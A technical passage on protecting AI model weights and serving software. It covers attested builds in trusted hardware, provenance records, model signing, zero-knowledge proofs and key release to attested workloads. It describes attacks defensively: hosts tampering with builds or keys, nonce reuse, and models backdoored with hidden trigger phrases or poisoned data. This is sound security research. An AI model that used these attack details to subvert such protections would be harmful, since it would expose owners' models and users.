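Builds run other people's code, including build scripts and package installers that can execute arbitrary commands. A malicious one inside the TEE could overwrite the record of which source the build used without changing the launch measurement. To prevent this, Hugenroth and colleagues divide the inside of the TEE in two. A small program called the Enclave Client observes the build, which runs in a sandbox that cannot access the client's memory.

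Their prototype uses AWS Nitro Enclaves and works like this:

1. A new commit triggers the build. The host starts a fresh enclave from a public image, whose measurement covers the observer, the sandbox software and the compilers.
2. The observer starts the sandbox and gives it a short-lived credential for the source repository.
3. The sandbox downloads the source code and build instructions, computes the commit hash and sends it to the observer. No code from the project has run yet.
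4. The observer stores the commit hash and refuses to accept another.
5. The build starts. From now on, the observer treats everything in the sandbox as untrusted.
6. When the build ends, the sandbox sends the observer a hash of the finished file.
7. The observer requests an attestation report covering the image's measurement, the commit hash and the file's hash.
8. The pipeline publishes the file with the report, and the host adds the report to a transparency log, a public record in which later changes are detectable. The host then destroys the enclave.

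The order of steps 3 to 5 makes the record reliable. An attacker might try to build malicious source but list a harmless commit in the report. However, the malicious code can't run until the observer has stored the real commit hash, which is then too late to replace. The host carries all the enclave's network traffic, so it could alter the source on the way in, but the report would then contain a different commit hash from the one in the repository.

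The file's hash in step 6 comes from the untrusted side. An attacker gains nothing by supplying a false hash, because verifiers hash the file they received and reject it if the result differs from the hash in the report.

This design would have made the SolarWinds attack much harder. Intruders who controlled the host could not have swapped a source file inside the enclave, and starting a modified builder image would have changed the measurement. In the XZ case, the attacker would have had to put the malicious build script in the repository, where reviewers might have noticed it.

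The researchers made attested builds of five packages that Debian had been unable to reproduce, as well as the Linux kernel and the Clang compiler, without changing their source code. A project that already uses GitHub Actions, a popular build service, typically needs to change fewer than ten lines of its configuration to adopt attested builds.

### Time and trust

The enclave took an average of 42 seconds to start, and builds took 14% longer than on an ordinary server. The researchers also tested a hardened sandbox, which intercepts every request the build makes to the operating system. They put its overhead at up to 68%. For a build that normally takes 20 minutes:

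- Standard sandbox: 20 × 1.14 = 22.8 minutes, plus 42 seconds, or about 23.5 minutes.
- Hardened sandbox: 20 × 1.68 = 33.6 minutes, plus 42 seconds, or about 34.3 minutes.

With hardening, the total time for all the test programs rose by 62%, but the compilation step for XZ Utils, one of the smaller programs, went from 16 seconds to 69. A build service can keep some enclaves running in advance so that builds don't have to wait for them to start.

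Hugenroth and colleagues checked the protocol with Tamarin, a tool similar to ProVerif. They considered four goals for an attacker: altering the source, altering the build's files, altering the builder image, and passing off a copied repository as the original. For each goal, Tamarin found an attack when they left out the corresponding check and none when they included it. The proof assumes that the TEE and the log work as intended. It covers the protocol but not its implementation, so it does not rule out a bug that lets a build escape from the sandbox.

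An attested build of public source code needs less protection from the TEE than serving a model does. The build has no secrets, so an attack that only reads memory does no harm. An attacker also has to interfere while the build is running, whereas someone trying to steal a model's weights can do so at any time during months of service. If researchers later find a flaw in the builder's firmware, verifiers can reject every report that lists the affected version, and the owner can rebuild. This works only if attackers cannot forge the firmware version in the report.

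Relying on an attested builder is also circular, because the verifier has to recognise the builder's measurement, so someone must show which source produced the builder. Automata, whose *TEE Compile* tool also runs builds in Nitro Enclaves, tells project owners in its documentation to download the builder image from "a trusted source". Hugenroth and colleagues recommend making the first builder image reproducible, but leave that to future work.

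### Kettle

Kettle, the build tool that Arko and Asad describe, has a reproducible builder image. Anyone can rebuild the image for a Kettle release from public source, compute its launch measurement for SEV-SNP or TDX, and add that value to a list of acceptable builders. One team does the tedious work of removing timestamps and paths from this image, so the projects that use it don't need reproducible builds of their own.

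Kettle also records the inputs in more detail. Each project must supply a lockfile, a standard list that fixes the version and hash of every dependency. Kettle hashes the source, the lockfile, each dependency and the compilers, and combines the results in a Merkle tree, a structure that hashes values in pairs until only one is left. With four inputs, the final value, or root, is:

root = H( H(source ‖ lockfile) ‖ H(library ‖ compiler) )

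Here each name stands for the hash of that input. Changing one byte of the library changes its hash, the hash of the right-hand pair and the root.

Hashing the inputs in a tree detects changes as well as hashing one long list, and it also lets the owner prove that the build used a particular library without revealing the other inputs. The owner discloses the library's hash, the compiler's hash and the combined hash of the left-hand pair, and the verifier recomputes the root from these three values. For a build with 1,000 inputs, the verifier needs only about ten hashes besides the library's own. A company could use this to show an auditor that it had installed a security fix while keeping the names of its internal packages secret.

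### The provenance record

Kettle writes its record in two existing formats so that other tools can read it. The outer format, in-toto, is a general one for statements about software. It identifies files by their hashes and has a field for the type of claim that follows. The claim uses SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), an industry specification for describing where, when and how a build took place.

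The SLSA record lists the build request separately from the inputs the build actually used. A request might name the main branch of a repository, which changes with every commit, while the list of resolved inputs gives the exact commit. A verifier should check both, because an attacker could ask a genuine builder to compile a lookalike repository and the resulting record would still be accurate.

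SLSA also defines levels of assurance for builds:

| Level | Main requirement |
|---|---|
| 1 | A record of how the build ran exists, though it may be unsigned |
| 2 | A hosted build service signs the record |
| 3 | The service isolates builds from each other and keeps its signing keys out of reach of build scripts |

Hugenroth and colleagues propose a fourth level for reproducible and attested builds. Arko and Asad aim for level 3, using the hardware's attestation key in place of the build service's signing key. Kettle puts a SHA-256 hash of the whole record in the first 32 bytes of the attestation report's free field, and a nonce from the build request in the remaining 32. The signed report serves as the signature on the record, so the build server holds no signing key that an intruder could steal.

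The verifier makes three checks:

1. The report's signature leads back to AMD or Intel, its measurement belongs to an accepted Kettle release, and the nonce is the one from the build request.
2. The hash of the record equals the first 32 bytes of the free field.
3. The hash of the file that the verifier received appears in the record.

In the example deployment, the file is the confidential VM's image. The owner can calculate the image's expected launch measurement and give it to the key service as a reference value. Anyone with the record can then trace a running server back to a commit.

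Kettle's main weakness is that it does not yet sandbox the build. Arko and Asad plan to add a sandbox and say that the cryptographic chain holds without one. That seems too optimistic, because Kettle and the project's build scripts run in the same VM. A malicious script that gained full privileges could presumably request an attestation report for a false record, and the report would have a valid signature and the expected launch measurement. Hugenroth and colleagues consider a sandbox necessary for this reason.

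A smaller problem is that Git, which most projects use to store source code, identifies commits with SHA-1, an old hash function. Researchers have produced two different files with the same SHA-1 hash. Kettle records the hashes of both the commit and its file tree, so an attacker would have to defeat both at once. Hashing each source file with a newer function would remove the problem.

### Keeping the source secret

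By default, the host receives the source code in readable form before the build. An owner with proprietary code can use Kettle's confidential mode instead, which attests the builder before sending it anything:

1. The owner sends a nonce with the request to start a VM. The hypervisor writes it into a field that is fixed before the VM boots.
2. The owner checks the VM's report, in which both the free field and the field set at launch depend on the nonce, and opens an attested TLS connection to Kettle.
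3. The owner sends the source over this connection. Kettle builds it and produces a second report, which covers the provenance record as usual.

The nonce in the field set at launch shows that the host started this VM for this request.

### Recording what a build actually read

A list of declared inputs can omit a file that the build reads. Muto and Suzaki (2026), in *Attestable Build Chain*, adapt a Linux feature that hashes files as programs open or run them, so that it logs the files and tools a reproducible build actually uses. The build runs in an SEV-SNP VM, where a virtual security chip protects the log against later changes. In their tests on four open-source projects, verification failed as intended when they substituted a tool or falsified the list of components. The extra logging slows builds, and they recommend it for releases rather than for the many builds developers run every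 day.

### One build on several vendors' hardware

An attested build requires the verifier to trust a single chip maker. Hugenroth and colleagues suggest reducing this dependence by running the same reproducible build in TEEs from different vendors, such as AMD, Intel and Arm. Each TEE produces an attestation report, and the verifier accepts the file only if all three reports give the same hash. The verifier would accept a false hash only if all three reported it, so it is safe as long as at least one vendor is honest.

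Ordinary reproducible builds offer a similar safeguard when independent people repeat them, but outsiders can't easily tell whether those people all used processors with the same compromised firmware, whereas the attestation reports identify the hardware. Combining the methods requires a reproducible build, and a backdoor in the source or the compiler would give the same bad result on all three machines. Hugenroth and colleagues' prototype runs only on Nitro Enclaves.

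### Code the owner won't publish

If the serving program is proprietary, users can't read its source, and an attested build shows them only that the program came from source code with a certain hash. Imamura (2026), in *Attestable Audit*, proposes running automated checks on the secret source inside a second TEE. These could include static analysis, fuzzing (feeding a program large numbers of unusual inputs), an AI model's review of the code, or the checking of a formal proof. Two certificates, each backed by an attestation report, connect the results to the running program:

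| Certificate | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Build | Hash of the source, hash of the build settings, measurement of the finished program |
| Audit | Hash of the source, hash of the build settings, the audit's settings and results |

The user obtains the server's measurement by ordinary remote attestation, finds the same measurement in the build certificate, and then checks that the build certificate and the auditor's certificate contain the same source and build-settings hashes. If they do, the program on the server came from the source that the auditor examined. The user sees neither the source nor the program. The builder and auditor have to be public, because otherwise the user would have to trust whoever supplied their measurements.

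The owner decides which certificates to show, and could run many audits and publish only a favorable one. To address this, Imamura proposes that users specify the audit settings they require. An audit's result is also only as reliable as the tool that produced it. A successful fuzzing run shows only that the program didn't fail on the inputs tried, so the program could still log prompts in other cases.

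Imamura also advises against letting the owner host the auditor. Someone with physical access to a machine may be able to extract its attestation key and forge certificates, and the owner has an obvious motive to do so. A cloud company with no stake in the result would be a better host.

The method could also apply to model weights. An auditor with access to a confidential GPU could run a benchmark, such as one for resistance to prompt injection (instructions hidden in the model's input), and link the score to the hash of the weights. The method is still mostly a proposal. Imamura's prototype runs a syntax check and the security scanner Bandit on a Python script inside SGX, and it covers only the creation of the audit certificate.

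### Zero-knowledge compilation

Ron and Monperrus (2026), in *Verifiable Provenance of Software Artifacts with Zero-Knowledge Compilation*, run the compiler without trusted hardware, in a zero-knowledge virtual machine that produces a proof that a program ran correctly. The virtual machine records every instruction and memory access, turns the record into a system of polynomial equations, and proves that the equations have a consistent solution. The proof comes with a hash of the source and the compiled output, and works only for the exact compiler that both sides agreed on. Verifiers have to trust the mathematics and the virtual machine's software, but they don't have to trust a chip maker.

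The researchers used ChibiCC, a teaching compiler of about 10,000 lines, to compile 200 randomly generated C programs and 52 files from cryptographic libraries (31 from OpenSSL and 21 from libsodium).

| Random programs | Median | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Source file | 2.4 KB | 83 KB |
| Ordinary compilation | 0.009 seconds | 0.07 seconds |
| Compilation with proof | 79 seconds | 979 seconds |
| Checking the proof | 50 seconds | 69 seconds |
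| Size of the proof and output | 2.8 MB | 114 MB |

Checking a proof is quick only compared with producing one, though Ron and Monperrus present it as quick. For the median program, checking takes about 5,000 times as long as ordinary compilation. The verifier needs the source anyway, to check its hash, so anyone who also has the compiler would do better to recompile the file and compare the results. Checking time grows slowly with program size, so proofs might be worthwhile for much larger builds, but the time to produce them grows in proportion to the source. At the rate for the largest file, producing a proof for 100 MB of source would take about two weeks.

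The proofs also cover only the translation of single files into assembly language, not the linking and packaging that turn them into a VM image. Verification correctly failed in every test with an altered compiler, source file or output. Most of those tests involved a single small change, so they show that the checks are in place but provide little evidence about whether a skilled attacker could forge a proof. Imamura considers zero-knowledge proofs impractical for whole software builds, and these figures support that view for now.

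### Malicious source code

None of these methods proves that the source is safe. Arko and Asad point out that if the repository contains a backdoor, an attested build reproduces it and accurately records the commit that introduced it. The XZ attacker hid the main part of the backdoor in the public repository, disguised as test data, and left out only the script that activated it. If the attacker had committed the script too, every check in this section would have passed.

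The compiler can be malicious as well. In 1984, as Hugenroth and colleagues recount, Ken Thompson described a compiler that inserts a backdoor into a chosen program, and also into new copies of itself, even when it compiles them from clean source. Two people who use the same malicious compiler will get identical programs with the same backdoor, so a reproducible build doesn't expose it. One defence is to build the compiler up from a very small program that people can inspect by hand, which is the aim of the Bootstrappable Builds project.

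A provenance record is more useful after somebody has found the problem. The owner of the example model could search the records for every image that contains a malicious package or came from a bad compiler, and have the key service stop accepting those images' measurements.

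## Signing model files and recording their origin

An attested build links the serving program to a commit, but the 140 GB of weights never pass through that build. If the owner put them on the VM's measured disk, each new set of weights would change the measurement, and every verifier would need a new reference value even though the code had not changed. Pattern Labs and Anthropic expect a well-designed loader to work with many models and to change rarely, whereas an owner may release new weights every few weeks.

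Weights also have no source code to review. Someone reading a commit might spot a line that logs prompts, but no one can tell from reading 70 billion numbers that a model misbehaves whenever it sees a secret trigger phrase. Retraining the model to check the weights is little help, because it costs as much as the original training and usually produces slightly different weights, since GPUs don't always add numbers in the same order. The evidence therefore has to concern the weights' history: who released them, what went into them, and how the model did in tests.

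### Signing a manifest

The simplest evidence is a signature. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) has a model-signing project led by people from Google, Nvidia and the security firm HiddenLayer. They announced version 1.0 in April 2025 (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*).

A large model is usually a folder. The example might consist of thirty weight files, a configuration file and a tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. Signing works like this:

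1. The tool hashes every file and lists the paths and hashes in a manifest.
2. It signs the manifest, in the in-toto format that Kettle also uses, and stores the signature in a separate file.
3. A verifier checks the signature, hashes the files again and compares the results with the manifest.

Because OpenSSF's format covers all the files with one signature, the check also fails if an attacker replaces only the tokenizer.

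The signer can use an ordinary key pair or Sigstore, a free signing service. With Sigstore, an engineer logs in through an existing account, and the service ties the signature to that identity and records it in a transparency log. The verification command in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* requires the user to name the expected identity and login provider. Naming them matters because anyone can sign a model, so a valid signature from an unknown person gives little assurance.

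A signature from a trusted identity shows that a model's files haven't changed since somebody signed them. According to the project's documentation, *model-signing 1.1.1*, it also shows that nobody has tampered with the model since training, but a signature can't reveal changes made between training and signing. In 2024 ByteDance dismissed an intern for sabotaging its models. If an insider does this before signing, the company will sign the sabotaged model. The signature also doesn't show what data the model learned from, and a signed file can still run malicious code when a program loads it.

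### Checking weights on the GPU with Sentry

Ideally, a server would check the weights every time it loads them, but hashing large files takes time. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) reports that hashing GPT2-XL (1.6 billion parameters, 8.6 GB) takes up to 26 seconds on a CPU. At that rate, the 140 GB model would take about seven minutes.

Sentry hashes the weights on the GPU instead. It divides them into blocks of 8,192 bytes, hashes each block in a separate GPU thread, and combines the results in a Merkle tree. The fastest version reads each layer in place in GPU memory and needs only 54 MB of extra memory for GPT2-XL. A slower version produces a hash for each layer, which would let an auditor check that fine-tuning (further training on a smaller dataset) did not change certain layers.

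Datasets need a different method because training programs shuffle the records, and a hash chain would give a different result for each order. Sentry adds the records' hashes together, since a sum doesn't depend on the order, and keeps a separate total for each supplier of data. The total is complete only after the program has read the whole dataset, so Sentry detects an altered record only after the model has trained on it, and the owner has to discard the run.

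Gan and Ghodsi compared Sentry with Sigstore-style hashing on a 64-core AMD workstation. The largest speedup for models was 269 times, with the SHA-3 hash function. SHA-256 is more common, and modern CPUs have special instructions for it. With SHA-256, the speedup was at most 30 times on the same GPU and 52 times on an A100. The baseline hashes the file from beginning to end, so some of the gain probably comes from Sentry's hash tree, which a 64-core CPU could also process in parallel. For a text dataset read in small batches, Sentry reduced authentication from 76% of data-loading time to 5%.

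Sentry assumes that the machine doing the check can be trusted, which isn't true of the rented server. The check would have to run inside the confidential VM and a GPU with its own TEE. Gan and Ghodsi suggested this combination but did not test it.

### Atlas

Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller (2025), in *Atlas*, record the steps that produced a model. Each step, such as cleaning the data or fine-tuning, runs inside a TEE together with an attestation client. The client does the following:

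1. It hashes the input files and asks a verification service whether they match their recorded values.
2. It monitors the step and collects details such as the training settings.
3. It hashes the output and signs a record of the step with a key generated in the TEE.
4. It includes the hashes of the records for all the inputs, and submits the new record to a transparency log.

The fourth step links the records into a chain. Someone with the finished model can follow the chain back through fine-tuning to the original dataset and check whether a step is missing or out of order.

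The prototype uses Intel TDX and works with Kubeflow, a common tool for running machine learning pipelines. It writes its records in C2PA, a format that technology and media companies developed for tracing the origin of photographs and video, and stores them in an extended version of Sigstore's log. Spoczynski and colleagues tested the prototype by fine-tuning BERT (a small language model) and a model that ranks search results. They report that training took less than 8% longer, but they call the result preliminary and don't define the baseline, so it's unclear whether the 8% includes the slowdown from the TEE.

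The design doesn't attest GPUs, where nearly all training of large models takes place. It also hashes whole files, so a host could alter a dataset on disk after the client hashes it but before the training program reads it.

### Property attestation

In property attestation, a TEE carries out a job and signs a statement that particular inputs and outputs belong together. Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues (2024), in *Laminator*, introduced the method for machine learning on Intel SGX. After training, the signed statement contains

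H(model), H(architecture), H(dataset), H(training settings)

and after an evaluation it contains

H(model), H(test set), score.

If the training record and the evaluation record contain the same model hash, H(model), then the model that received the evaluation score was trained on the recorded dataset. A customer can check that a running server uses this model by comparing H(model) with the hash of the weights in the server's attestation report, without seeing the weights or the data.

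The job is an ordinary Python script, and the enclave's measurement covers it. Verifiers keep a list of accepted measurements and the claim allowed for each, so they reject a statement about training from a script approved for reporting accuracy.

Laminator added at most 0.32% to training time in SGX, but the baseline was very slow because SGX can't use a GPU. One text classifier with only 2 million parameters took 59 hours to train, so the tenth of a second for hashing and signing was negligible by comparison.

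*PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to language models, using a TDX confidential VM and an Nvidia H100 GPU. The signed statement includes the GPU's attestation. PAL\*M also covers quantization, which compresses weights by storing them less precisely. Quantization changes the model's hash, so without a signed statement for this step, the chain of statements would not link the compressed model an owner deploys to the original.

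PAL\*M closes the gap that Atlas leaves when a dataset stays on the host's disk. It hashes each record as the training program reads it, and multiplies the hashes together modulo a large prime. Using the toy hashes from the measured boot example and the prime 997, three records give

412 × 58 × 730 mod 997 = 568

in any order. If the host alters the second record so that it hashes to 219, the result is 632. PAL\*M adds each record's index before hashing it, so the host can't swap two records unnoticed either.

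The baseline in the tests was the same job in the same confidential VM without PAL\*M's measurements. The table below gives the overhead as an increase over that baseline. The paper gives it as a share of the total time, which makes it look smaller.

| Job | Baseline | Increase, data in memory | Increase, data on disk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 401 minutes | 0.01% | 5.9% |
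| Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 258–268 minutes | 0.2% | 1.4% |
| Testing Llama 3.1 on MMLU, a set of exam questions | 8 minutes | 2.6% | 12.6% |
| Preparing a dataset | 4 minutes | 0.4% | 60% |

Multiplying in a record's hash takes about 2.4 milliseconds for any job, so it slows jobs that do little work per record proportionally more. Attesting a single answer from Llama 3.1 tripled the time, mostly because PAL\*M hashed the whole model first. A server that hashes its weights once at start-up would avoid most of the added time.

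These statements are only as reliable as the script and the data. Duddu and colleagues point out that attesting that training used a privacy technique doesn't show that the technique was implemented correctly. The dataset could also contain poisoned records, and its hash would still match. Property attestation has the same weakness at run time as other attestation, which EVOLVE, a later system from the PAL\*M group, is meant to solve.

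### The cost of zero-knowledge proofs

Zero-knowledge proofs can cover training as well as compilation, but with much more overhead than a TEE. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) reports that one pass of logistic regression, a very simple model, over 262,144 records took 72 seconds and produced a 350 MB proof. The paper's own method, in which an auditor repeats the training, took 7 seconds, but the auditor has to see the data.

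Proving time for neural networks varies widely. *zkDL* (2023) reports less than a second per training step for a network with 10 million parameters, while Chantasantitam and colleagues cite about 15 minutes per step for an image network called VGG11. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reduces the work by proving changes only to an adapter, a small set of weights added to a fixed model. Each step still takes 16.8 seconds to prove, so 10,000 steps would take nearly two days. PAL\*M added less than four minutes to its whole fine-tuning run for Llama 3.1, which also used an adapter. The two runs aren't directly comparable, but the gap in time is so large that the differences between them hardly matter.

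Checking the proofs takes little compute. The final proof in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* is about 4 MB, and a laptop can check it in 0.18 seconds.

The work of proving every step also grows with the length of training, as Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2025) note. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, avoid this by working with the finished model. The owner commits to the weights, then proves how well the model predicts a set of test texts. In this kind of proof, according to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), the auditor chooses the inputs, which makes it hard to prepare a model for the test. Proving took 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion parameters, though this covers only some of the model's operations. The result is closer to an attested evaluation than to an attestation of training, since it doesn't show which data produced the weights.

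Trusted execution environments (TEEs) are the only one of these options that currently looks practical for a model with 70 billion parameters, but no one has shown that they work for training at that scale.

### From the end of training to the registry

When training ends, the 140 GB of weights are normally unencrypted on the training cluster, and they remain exposed until the owner encrypts them for the registry. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two ways to deal with this.

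The owner secures the training servers as well as possible, encrypts the weights and deletes the unencrypted originals. Training programs regularly save checkpoints, and there may be more copies on evaluation servers and in backups, so the owner has to find them all. The owner also needs a safe backup of the decryption key, since losing the key would mean losing the model. Outsiders have to take the deletion on trust, because no attestation report can show that a copy doesn't exist.

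If a model is trained inside a TEE and its weights are encrypted before they leave, even the owner never has a readable copy. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest that this could suit models that need SL4 or SL5. The hardware is becoming more suitable. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes protection that covers the GPUs' memory and the links between GPUs in one server. But training a 70-billion-parameter model from scratch takes many servers, and both Atlas and PAL\*M leave distributed training to future work.

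An owner who starts from a public model has an easier task. Only the fine-tuned weights are secret, and fine-tuning with an adapter could probably fit on one server with several GPUs. The process might look like this:

1. A confidential VM fine-tunes the public model and signs a statement with the hashes of the base model, dataset, settings and new weights.
2. It tests the new model and signs the score.
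3. It writes a manifest of the readable files, which the owner signs. The serving program will need these hashes to check the weights after decrypting them.
4. It encrypts the files and uploads them to the registry with the manifest and both statements.

A customer or auditor could then check some claims about the model but not others:

| Claim | Evidence | Whom or what the verifier trusts |
|---|---|---|
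| The files haven't changed since release | Signed manifest | The owner's signing key or account |
| The model came from this base model, dataset and settings | Training attestation | The chip makers and the training script |
| The model got this score | Evaluation attestation | The chip makers and the test script |
| No required step is missing | Chain of records, as in Atlas | The chip makers and the log |
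| The training data contained nothing malicious | None from the hardware | Whoever vetted the data |
| The model has no hidden backdoor | Test results, which may miss it | Whoever designed the tests |
| Nobody kept a readable copy | None if training took place outside a TEE | The owner |

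## Releasing the model's key only to an attested workload

Nobody can read the 140 GB of encrypted weights in the registry without the decryption key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore accept weaker protection for the weights than for the TEE, and suggest keeping them in ordinary cloud storage. The key service needs much stronger protection because it controls access to the key.

### Envelope encryption

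The owner normally uses two keys. The data key, a string of 32 random bytes, encrypts the weights. The key-encryption key stays in the key service and encrypts, or "wraps", the data key. The wrapped data key is useless on its own, so the owner can store it next to the weights.

With this arrangement, called envelope encryption, the key service handles only the 32-byte data key, however large the model is. Nobody has to know either key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that decrypting the model now depends on having permission under the service's policy rather than on knowing a key. This is true only until the service releases the data key. If the serving program leaks that key, anyone who has the encrypted file can decrypt the model.

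The data key can be secret from the moment it is created. When an attested program requests a new data key from Amazon's key service, the service returns two encrypted copies. Only that program can decrypt the first copy. The second is wrapped under the key-encryption key, and the program uploads it with the weights.

### Encrypting 140 GB with AES-GCM

The usual cipher for the weights is AES-GCM, which encrypts data and also produces a 16-byte tag that exposes any later change. It works on blocks of 16 bytes. For each block, AES combines the key with a 12-byte nonce and a 4-byte counter to produce 16 unpredictable bytes, called the keystream. It then combines them with the data using XOR, which gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they match:

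ciphertext = plaintext ⊕ AES(key, nonce ‖ counter)

A 4-byte counter has 2^32 possible values, and two of them are not available for data. One encryption can therefore cover at most

(2^32 − 2) × 16 = 2^36 − 32 = 68,719,476,704 bytes,

or about 68.7 GB. This limit comes from the standard that defines the cipher, Dworkin's *Recommendation for Block Cipher Modes of Operation* (2007). Since 140 ÷ 68.7 is slightly more than 2, the model needs at least three pieces. A program that ignored the limit would run out of counter values and start reusing the keystream. Software doesn't always prevent this. *cipher*, a change submitted to a cryptographic library on GitLab, adds a check on the length.

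If the model is a folder of thirty weight files, each is about 4.7 GB and fits in one encryption. The limit matters when the owner packs the folder into a single archive or disk image. Three equal pieces might look like this:

| Piece | Part of the file | Nonce | Associated data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 46.7 GB | 1 | Release 7, piece 1 of 3 |
| 2 | 46.7 to 93.3 GB | 2 | Release 7, piece 2 of 3 |
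| 3 | 93.3 to 140 GB | 3 | Release 7, piece 3 of 3 |

The associated data is a label that the tag covers but the cipher doesn't encrypt. When the serving program decrypts a piece, it supplies the label that piece should have. If the host has swapped pieces 1 and 2, or substituted a piece from release 6, the tag doesn't match and decryption fails. The label also includes the total number of pieces, so the program can detect a missing last piece.

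Smaller pieces are more practical. The program shouldn't use any of a piece before checking its tag, so with three pieces it would have to hold 46.7 GB of unchecked data. Pieces of 64 MB avoid this, and several processor cores can decrypt them in parallel. The nonces and tags for all 2,188 pieces take up only 61 KB.

### Why nonces must never repeat

Two pieces encrypted with the same key and nonce share a keystream. Suppose four bits of the keystream are 0011. Piece A contains 1100 and encrypts to 1111, while piece B contains 1010 and encrypts to 1001. A thief who XORs the two ciphertexts gets 0110, which is also the XOR of the two plaintexts, because the keystream cancels out. If the thief knows that piece A contains 1100, XORing that with 0110 gives 1010, the contents of piece B.

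Someone stealing a fine-tuned public model would already know much of the plaintext, because the tokenizer and any unchanged layers can be downloaded. A repeated nonce can also reveal the secret value used to compute the authentication tags, which would let the host forge pieces that pass the authentication check.

Numbering the pieces prevents nonces from repeating within one run. But if a job crashes, restarts from nonce 1 with the same data key, and encrypts a file that has since changed, it reuses nonces on different data. Generating a new data key for every run removes that risk.

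Another option is to choose nonces at random, for which the usual limit is 2^32 encryptions per key. Even at that limit, the chance of a repeat is only about one in 8.6 billion if the random number generator is good. Encrypting 2,188 pieces is far below the limit, but a service that encrypts for millions of customers might reach it, so AWS derives a separate key for each encryption.

The IRTF, a research body that works alongside the IETF, suggests a variant called AES-GCM-SIV for cases where nobody can guarantee unique nonces, because it leaks very little if a nonce repeats. It encrypts at about two-thirds of the speed of AES-GCM because it reads the data twice, but its decryption speed is within 5% of AES-GCM's. That suits model weights, which the owner encrypts once and servers decrypt every time they start. NIST, the US standards agency, announced in March 2024 that it would revise its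 2007 AES-GCM standard, and later asked for comments on variants for very high volumes of data.

### The release protocol

The server now needs the data key. The sequence below follows Pattern Labs and Anthropic's reference design, with the fresh attestation nonce that Nvidia's *Required Capabilities* also demands. (It has nothing to do with the nonces that encrypt the weights.)

1. The serving program starts in the confidential VM and generates a new key pair. The private key exists only in the VM's memory.
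2. The program opens a TLS connection to the key service and checks the service's certificate. The service sends a nonce.
3. The program requests an attestation report, with a hash of the nonce and its public key in the free field.
4. It sends the key service the report, the public key and the wrapped data key.
5. The key service checks the report's signature and the hash. It then compares the measurement, debugging setting and firmware versions with its policy.
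6. If everything matches, the service unwraps the data key, encrypts it to the program's public key and sends back the result.
7. The program recovers the data key and erases its private key. It decrypts the weights and compares them with the signed manifest.

All these messages pass through the host's network. If the host replaces the public key with its own, the hash check in step 5 fails. If it starts a modified image, the measurement does not match the expected value. The host can record the reply in step 6 but cannot read it. According to AWS, Amazon's version leaves the field that normally carries the readable key empty and puts the encrypted key in a separate field.

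An attacker who forwards a genuine server's report can't read the reply without stealing that server's private key in the short time before the program erases it. A server whose hardware protection is already broken is a more serious problem, as in the diversion attacks on attested TLS. It can run the approved image and receive the data key unless the policy also lists the chips that the owner accepts.

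The program must check the key service's certificate in step 2. Otherwise, a hostile host could impersonate the service and supply a different data key along with a different model. The signed manifest would reveal the substitution at step 7, provided the program's measured image contains the owner's verification key.

### Where the key service runs

Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe three places for the key service.

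| Location | Whom or what the owner trusts | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The cloud company's own key service | The cloud company and everyone who can administer the owner's account | A thief who takes over the account can change the policy |
| A server that the owner runs | The owner's administrators and the server's security | The owner has to build secure key storage and check attestation reports correctly |
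| A program inside a TEE | The chip maker and the program's code | The key is lost when the TEE stops, unless it has somewhere safe to keep it |

The cloud company's key management service is the most convenient because it can already check some attestation reports. AWS accepts them from Nitro Enclaves and from NitroTPM, which provides similar evidence for ordinary Amazon servers. The owner makes the expected measurement a condition in the key's policy. In both cases Amazon's system supplies the evidence, so an owner who chose AMD or Intel hardware to avoid trusting Amazon would have to trust Amazon after all.

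Microsoft's service sends the TEE the protected key itself, whereas Amazon's keeps the key-encryption key and unwraps data keys on request. A compromised TEE on Azure could therefore leak a key that unwraps several data keys. Microsoft's *Secure Key Release feature with AKV and Azure Confidential Computing (ACC)*, a page from around 2024, says that only Microsoft's own attestation service can verify the TEE, but its *Azure Key Vault secure key release policy grammar* says that others may work if they use the expected format. By default, Microsoft runs the host, the verifier and the key service.

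The example policy on the 2024 page is also too weak for the owner's purposes. It requires an AMD SEV-SNP machine that meets Azure's rules for confidential VMs, but doesn't specify any measurement of the owner's software. Any compliant VM would pass, whatever program it was running, if the caller had permission to request the key. An owner who copied the example would be relying on an ordinary access control list to keep the key from other programs.

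If the owner runs the key service on their own server, the cloud company can't reach it, and an attacker who comes through the cloud account can't edit its policy. Anyone who takes over the owner's server still can, so Pattern Labs and Anthropic overstate the protection when they say it eliminates the risk of policy edits by an attacker. They also warn that checking attestation reports correctly is hard. Cocos AI's software, for example, could accept a report with an empty free field.

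#### Why RAND's top levels need a key service inside a TEE

Only a key service inside a TEE satisfies RAND's SL4 rule that the key must never leave the TEE. A cloud key service or an owner's server outside a TEE breaks the rule, even with a perfect release policy. Its administrators can arrange to use the key, and a state-backed group can bribe an administrator or take over an account.

The difficulty is storing the key, because a TEE's memory disappears when it stops and the host controls the disk. Some processors can "seal" data by encrypting it with a key derived from a secret in the chip and the program's measurement. Only the same program on the same chip can then read the data, so a failed chip or a software update makes a sealed model key unrecoverable unless the owner has planned for it. Where sealing is unavailable, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest an enclave that never shuts down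 and keeps the key in its encrypted memory. A cautious owner would run several such enclaves in different places, which could pass the key to each other after checking each other's attestation reports.

Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* describes a commercial version, a key broker for Kubernetes that runs in its own confidential VM. The broker sends the key in encrypted form to a second confidential VM that serves the model. Because the key moves between two TEEs, whether this meets RAND's condition depends on how strictly one reads "only within the TEE".

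SL5 goes further with what RAND calls an irrecoverable key policy, which forbids any backup route to a key that protects the weights. If the key is lost, the data is lost permanently. One of RAND's two storage options for SL5 also keeps the weights, as well as their keys, inside specialised tamperproof devices. An owner who follows these rules accepts that a hardware fault could destroy a model that cost tens of millions of dollars to train.

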